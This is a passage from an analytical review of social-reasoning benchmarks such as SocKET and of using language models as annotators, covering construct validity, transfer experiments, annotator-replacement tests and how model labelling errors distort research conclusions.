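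| It will use this judgement in conversation | Scores that predict how people react to its replies | None from these labels |

Collecting more requests of the same kind would help only with the first claim. The second is easy to overlook because a benchmark's name is usually broader than its contents. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds test items for a described use across more than 20 benchmark suites. When they changed a query from Python programming to Go programming, the number of relevant items dropped sharply. A model's "programming" score may therefore be weak evidence about Go, and a "politeness" score may be weak evidence about refusals, apologies or condolences.

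### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. They started from 46,114 papers, narrowed them down with keywords and GPT-4o mini, and had 29 experts judge those that remained.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with people. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because chance-corrected agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52. The figure for statistical comparisons is probably more reliable than the one for contested definitions, because it is easier to see whether a paper reports error bars than to decide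 whether a definition is contested.

The review ends with eight recommendations, all of which apply to the four tasks: define the construct, measure only that construct, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the test's validity.

SocKET's questions contain no definitions, but these would be easy to add. Testing only the intended skill is harder, because every question also tests whether the model can follow the answer format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such side skills separately. For the bias pairs, a tester could ask which of two sentences mentions a colour and require an answer in the same form, "the first sentence" or "the second sentence" followed by a few fixed words. If a model fails this test, it has a problem with the format, and its bias score should not count as evidence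 of whether it can recognise bias.

None of the four tasks has a representative set of items. For example, the same-side pairs all concern gay marriage, and the hyperbole sentences are those an early classifier flagged. All four tasks also reuse older data. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting results on both the original and the modified version. This would be especially useful for politeness, because SocKET added the middling requests that the original study left out, and the difference between the two scores would show how much harder they make the task. The testers could also keep some newly labelled items secret to prepare for contamination.

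The statistics need not be complicated. Suppose that two models judge the same 1,000 requests, that only the first is right on 90 of them, and that only the second is right on 60. The first model leads by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{90+60}}{1000} \approx 0.012,$$

so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead. With 100 requests and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.039, and the same lead would mean very little.

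The same-side pairs are the best suited to error analysis because each pair belongs to one of seven kinds, such as negation or paraphrase. A tester could similarly sort hyperbole errors into stock phrases the model missed and literal descriptions of extremes that it mistook for exaggeration.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, scores on the bias pairs can support a claim about predicting Wikipedia edits, and anyone who wants to claim more should explain why the edits are evidence for the broader claim.

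### Whether SocKET's tasks belong together

Choi and colleagues tested SocKET's categories by fine-tuning a model on one task, running it on the test items of another, and correlating its predictions with the second task's labels. They did this for every pair of 55 tasks, having excluded the three that require marking a passage. If the categories are sound, a model trained on one task should predict labels well for other tasks in the same category and less well for tasks in other categories.

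Three categories showed clear clusters: offensiveness, sentiment and emotion, and other social factors. There were few correlations within the other two categories, which were trustworthiness and humour and sarcasm. Politeness, which SocKET includes among the social factors, transferred strongly to and from many offensiveness tasks.

The correlation between politeness and offensiveness makes sense, since insults are both impolite and offensive. It also raises doubts about discriminant validity, because a model that only noticed insults would do fairly well on both tasks. One of the two politeness datasets draws partly on tweets collected for research on offensive language, so some of the correlation may come from the choice of texts. A better test would remove every text with an insult or a swear word and check whether the correlation remains. A model needs to do more than detect abuse to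 recognise that "Send me the file" can be impolite without being offensive.

Choi and colleagues report only the absolute size of each correlation, because a negative correlation is also informative. This is reasonable for finding related tasks, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on politeness treats offensive texts as impolite, as it should, or as polite. Absolute correlations also average above zero even when two tasks are unrelated. With $n$ test items, chance produces an average of about $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.02 for the Stanford requests but 0.20 for the 17 same-side pairs.

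The cluster of offensiveness tasks is weaker evidence for a shared ability than it looks, because 13 of the 24 tasks are different questions about just two collections of texts. A model trained on one of these 13 tasks has already learned the vocabulary and topics of several others.

The weak correlations among the trustworthiness tasks may mean that lying, bragging, exaggeration and bias have little in common. They may also mean that the models didn't learn the tasks well enough to transfer anything. Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the true labels of task $A$ at $r_A$, the true labels of $A$ and $B$ correlate at $r_{AB}$, and the predictions are related to $B$ only through $A$. The measured correlation is then

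$$r = r_A \times r_{AB}.$$

If $r_A$ is 0.2 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.5, the result is 0.1, even though the two properties are clearly related. This could plausibly happen with lying, where the fine-tuned DeBERTa scored only 0.58.

The answer format probably also lowers the correlations with the bias pairs. A model trained to detect hyperbole gives one answer for its whole input, but the bias label marks which of the input's two sentences is biased. Even if biased sentences were often hyperbolic, the model could not identify the biased one.

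### Training on all the tasks together

Choi and colleagues also tested whether training on one social task helps with others. They first trained a model on many tasks together, either within a category or across all of SocKET, and then fine-tuned it on each task separately. The table shows the average scores, with an asterisk marking those that differed significantly from the scores for single-task training.

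| Category | Single task | Own category first | All tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.66 | 0.64* | 0.62* |
| Sentiment and emotion | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Humour and sarcasm | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74* |
| Other social factors | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Offensiveness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

No category improved with the extra training. Trustworthiness fell from 0.66 to 0.62, and fell even when that training came only from its own category. If all these tasks relied on one general ability that a model could practise, one would expect at least some gain. Choi and colleagues note that this contradicts what social science would predict about how people process social information.

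The mix of training data may also have caused the drop. Offensiveness tasks make up 62% of SocKET's items and trustworthiness tasks only 6%. Unless the researchers balanced the tasks during training, the shared model mostly learned to recognise offensive comments and may have had to unlearn some of this afterwards. The model was also small, and larger ones can often learn many tasks with less interference, so the drop is weak evidence about how a current model represents social knowledge.

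Neither experiment directly tests whether social knowledge is one ability. The transfer experiment depends on which properties occur in the same texts. A person could be good at recognising both lies and hyperbole because both require working out what a speaker intends, even though few sentences are both a lie and hyperbole. Psychologists look for a shared ability by checking whether people who do well on one test also do well on another. The equivalent here would be to compare many models.

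Such a comparison needs a control, because models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. In SocKET's zero-shot results, FLAN-T5-XXL and GPT-3.5 had the two highest averages in nearly every category, but that could reflect their ability to follow instructions. A tester should include tests with no social content, such as arithmetic, in the same answer format. The results would be evidence of a specifically social ability only if the social scores correlated more closely with one another than with the scores on the non-social tests.

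### Texts without a speaker or a setting

*Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) lists what people use to interpret language: who is speaking and to whom, their relationship, the context, the norms and culture around them, and what they want to achieve. SocKET's items leave out nearly all of this. Choi and colleagues, who built SocKET, acknowledge that context can dramatically change what a message means, but say too few datasets included it at the time.

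The annotators often lacked the context too, so leaving it out doesn't necessarily make the comparison with people unfair. In the Stanford study, however, the annotators had to imagine that each request came from a co-worker by email, and SocKET's question omits this instruction. A model's labels may reasonably differ on some requests if it treats them as messages from a customer to a company or between friends.

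More generally, a score on isolated texts doesn't show whether a model would use context or ignore it. To find out, a tester could show each sentence in two settings that lead people to opposite judgements, and count the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. For example, "Nice of you to join us" is friendly to a guest who arrives on time and a reprimand to an employee who is late. A model that ignored the setting would give the same answer both times, so it would get half of the individual judgements right but none of the pairs.

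### Labelling a remark and replying to it

Recognising rudeness is only part of behaving politely. In a conversation, a model also has to decide whether to respond, think of something to say, and notice when an earlier remark was badly received. Yang and colleagues argue that tests of social awareness must therefore go beyond static benchmarks and multiple-choice questions and become interactive. Their position paper supports this recommendation with argument rather than an experiment.

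Results from SI-Bench offer some direct evidence, and suggest that recognising what is happening in a conversation is not enough to respond well. The best models beat a human expert at reasoning about real conversations but wrote worse replies than people. Conversely, a model that has learned to write courteous replies by habit may still be poor at judging the politeness of other people's requests.

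A tester could separate these possibilities by having a model write replies, mixing them with replies written by people, and later asking the same model to label them all for politeness. Human readers would judge the same replies. If readers found one of the model's replies cold and the model also labelled it cold, the model could recognise the problem but had failed to avoid it. If the model labelled that reply warm, its judgement differed from the readers'.

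Comparing many models would show whether the benchmark has predictive validity. If models with higher politeness scores also received better ratings from the people they talked to, a developer could use the benchmark as a cheap substitute for a user study. As with the search for a general social ability, the tester would have to check that the politeness score predicts those ratings better than an ordinary test of knowledge or reasoning.

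### When agreement is all that matters

A researcher who wants to label a million posts may not care how a model produces its labels, as long as they are as good as a person's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether they are, which requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the others.

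For annotator $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as the annotator does, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats the annotator if a statistical test supports

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the model's labels. After a correction for testing several annotators, the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

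The size of the allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than an annotator on 15, worse on 22 and equally well on the rest, so that $\rho_j^f$ is 0.78 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.85. The model doesn't beat this annotator with the allowance of 0.1 that Calderon and colleagues use for crowd workers, but it does (p ≈ 0.02) with the 0.2 that they use for experts because expert labels cost more. A model can therefore "beat" an expert while agreeing with the other experts somewhat less well than that expert does. This may be a sensible trade-off for a research team, but it doesn't show that the model has an expert's judgement.

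Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. These are GPT-4o's zero-shot results on the five datasets with fixed categories.

| Task | Agreement among people (Fleiss' kappa) | Accuracy against the majority | Annotators beaten | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 0.26 | 0.38 | 50% | Yes |
| Emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers | 0.53 | 0.63 | 75% | Yes |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0% | No |
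| Framing in climate articles | 0.57 | 0.80 | 100% | Yes |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 0.74 | 0.90 | 90% | Yes |

The test compares a model with individual people, who may themselves match the majority only rarely. GPT-4o passed in one case with an accuracy of 0.38 and failed in another with 0.68, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to whether it could replace people.

A model can also pass a task despite weaknesses in part of it. Annotators rated emotional support replies on ten aspects. All the models did well on sensitivity, but they all failed on the same four others. Calderon and colleagues say the aspects models struggled with often require more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

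*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the original and altered sets, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed (35%) when the models reasoned step by step. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed most often, on 16 of the 20 datasets. No model passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness, even though people agreed very closely on loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90.

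The allowance grows as human agreement falls. In the study of wrong conclusions described below, human agreement (alpha) is 0.38 for the Stanford requests from Wikipedia and 0.26 for those from Stack Exchange. A model could pass while lowering these values to about 0.32 and 0.19. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random labels sometimes pass when human agreement is below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. The politeness data are only slightly above this minimum.

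Neither test rewards a model for representing a minority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks with categories, a model does best on their test by always giving the majority answer. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators, and found that a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated. They suggest testing the model separately within each group whose views matter.

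### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

A research team usually needs labels to answer a further question, such as whether administrators are less polite than other editors. A model can match most of the labels and still lead to the wrong answer if it makes more mistakes on one group's texts than on the other's.

Suppose a model labels 2,000 requests from administrators and 2,000 from other editors, and half of each group's requests are polite. It labels 95% of administrators' requests correctly, whether polite or impolite. For other editors, it labels 95% of the polite requests correctly but wrongly labels 15% of the impolite ones polite. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, yet it labels 50% of administrators' requests polite and 55% of other editors'. This false difference is about three standard errors from zero, and labelling more requests would make it look more certain.

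Random mistakes tend to do the opposite and hide real differences. If a model correctly labels 80% of polite requests and 80% of impolite ones in both groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points between the groups shrinks to 6.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model-made labels change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including politeness on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models with several prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not (a false positive), did not show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite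 direction.

Their overall measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{misses} + \text{reversals}}{2}.$$

For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26%, 32% and 4%, which gives a risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. The 31% does not estimate how many published findings are wrong, because that depends on how many of the tested differences are real.

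The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. Better labels generally meant lower risk, but some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 above 0.9 and still led to many wrong conclusions. Close agreement among the human annotators didn't predict lower risk, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee sound conclusions. That test checks only whether the model agrees with people as well as a person does, so a model can pass even if it makes more mistakes on one of the groups a researcher wants to compare than on another.

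Choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results makes the problem much worse. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as free of error, a doubtful assumption for politeness, on which annotators agreed only modestly. A second group of people would have reached different conclusions on some hypotheses, especially those near the threshold for significance, so some of the risk would remain without a model. The researchers report that their estimates stay largely stable when they allow for uncertainty in the human results. The models they tested are from the generation of GPT-4o. Newer ones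 probably make fewer mistakes, though the remaining mistakes could differ between groups.

Using more human labels was the safest remedy in the study. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to around 10%, although a sample that small misses many real differences. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used a model. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but some raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

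The 2013 study of politeness and power also relied on a classifier's scores. Its gap of 0.04 between users with high and low reputations is small enough that differences in the classifier's errors on the two groups could have produced it, so the study's check against human ratings is important.

### Mistakes that lean in one direction

Models may make uneven mistakes because some labels are more socially acceptable than others. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for this social-desirability bias in three open models with 7 billion parameters. The audit used four prompts and six tasks, each with up to 860 tweets. The results below are for hate speech and for stance on abortion with a neutral prompt.

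| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share hateful | Estimated share against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% |
| Human labels | – | – | 43.0% | 67.5% |

Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled most harmless tweets hateful. Zephyr tended to flag too little, most clearly on offensive language, where it missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of the others. On abortion, all three models identified far too few opposing tweets and labelled too many neutral. None of the prompts fixed these problems for all the models.

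Zephyr's estimate for hate speech was exactly right, but only because its two kinds of mistake cancelled out. It missed about as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. The balance depends on how common hate speech is. If the share of hateful tweets fell to 10% and Zephyr's error rates stayed the same, its estimate would be

$$0.10 \times 0.684 + 0.90 \times 0.239 \approx 0.28.$$

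A researcher who checked only the total would then report that hate speech fell from 43% to 28%, when it fell to 10%.

The audit shows that the mistakes are lopsided, but not that social desirability causes them. Kotte suggests that Zephyr avoids an unpleasant label, while Mistral and Qwen2.5 apply it too readily so as not to seem permissive. If so, a prompt that stresses safety should have made Mistral and Qwen2.5 flag more tweets, but they flagged slightly fewer. On abortion, the models may have required a more explicit statement than the annotators did before labelling a tweet as opposed. A tester could check Kotte's explanation by renaming the labels "category A" and "category B" and keeping the definitions. If the mistakes came from reluctance to use words such as "hateful", they should become less lopsided.

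These models are small and at least two years behind the best ones, so the percentages are poor estimates of how a leading model would do. The method of checking is still useful. Anyone using a model to measure opinion should report how often it wrongly applies each label and how often it misses it, as well as the overall accuracy.

### Ranking systems and finding failures

Benchmark authors can reasonably reply that they never claimed to measure all of this. Choi and colleagues call SocKET a "starting point" and say it doesn't capture all social knowledge. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety research, also conclude that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if people interpret them carefully. An imperfect test may still show which of two systems is better.

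For random errors in the labels, this reply holds. If a share $e$ of the labels in a yes-or-no task is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the models' answers, a model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected score of

$$e + (1 - 2e)\,a.$$

Wrong labels shrink the gap between two models' expected scores, but the better model's remains higher. If one label in five is wrong, as may be roughly true of the politeness requests, models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% would be expected to score 74% and 71%. With enough items, a tester could still tell which model is better.

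The ranking becomes unreliable when something other than the intended judgement helps one model more than another. In the same example, if the weaker model had memorised the labels of a tenth of the items, its score would rise to about 74% and the gap would disappear. The answer format can also favour one model. Diddee and colleagues found that some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came almost last when they had to continue a text. A ranking is more convincing if it stays the same on a second test with different texts and a different format.

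Small gaps between leading models call for particular caution. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning the best models' scores had become hard to tell apart. On a task with noisy labels, scores can become this close well below 100%.

Finding failures demands less of a test than ranking systems does. If nearly everyone understands that "does not violate" reverses "violates" and a model repeatedly misses it, the model has a real weakness, even if the test items cover only one topic. The tester must first rule out unclear questions, wrong labels and badly formed answers. Difficult or unusual items make weaknesses easier to find, but the failure rate on them can't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, a tester needs a random sample of the texts the model will judge in practice.
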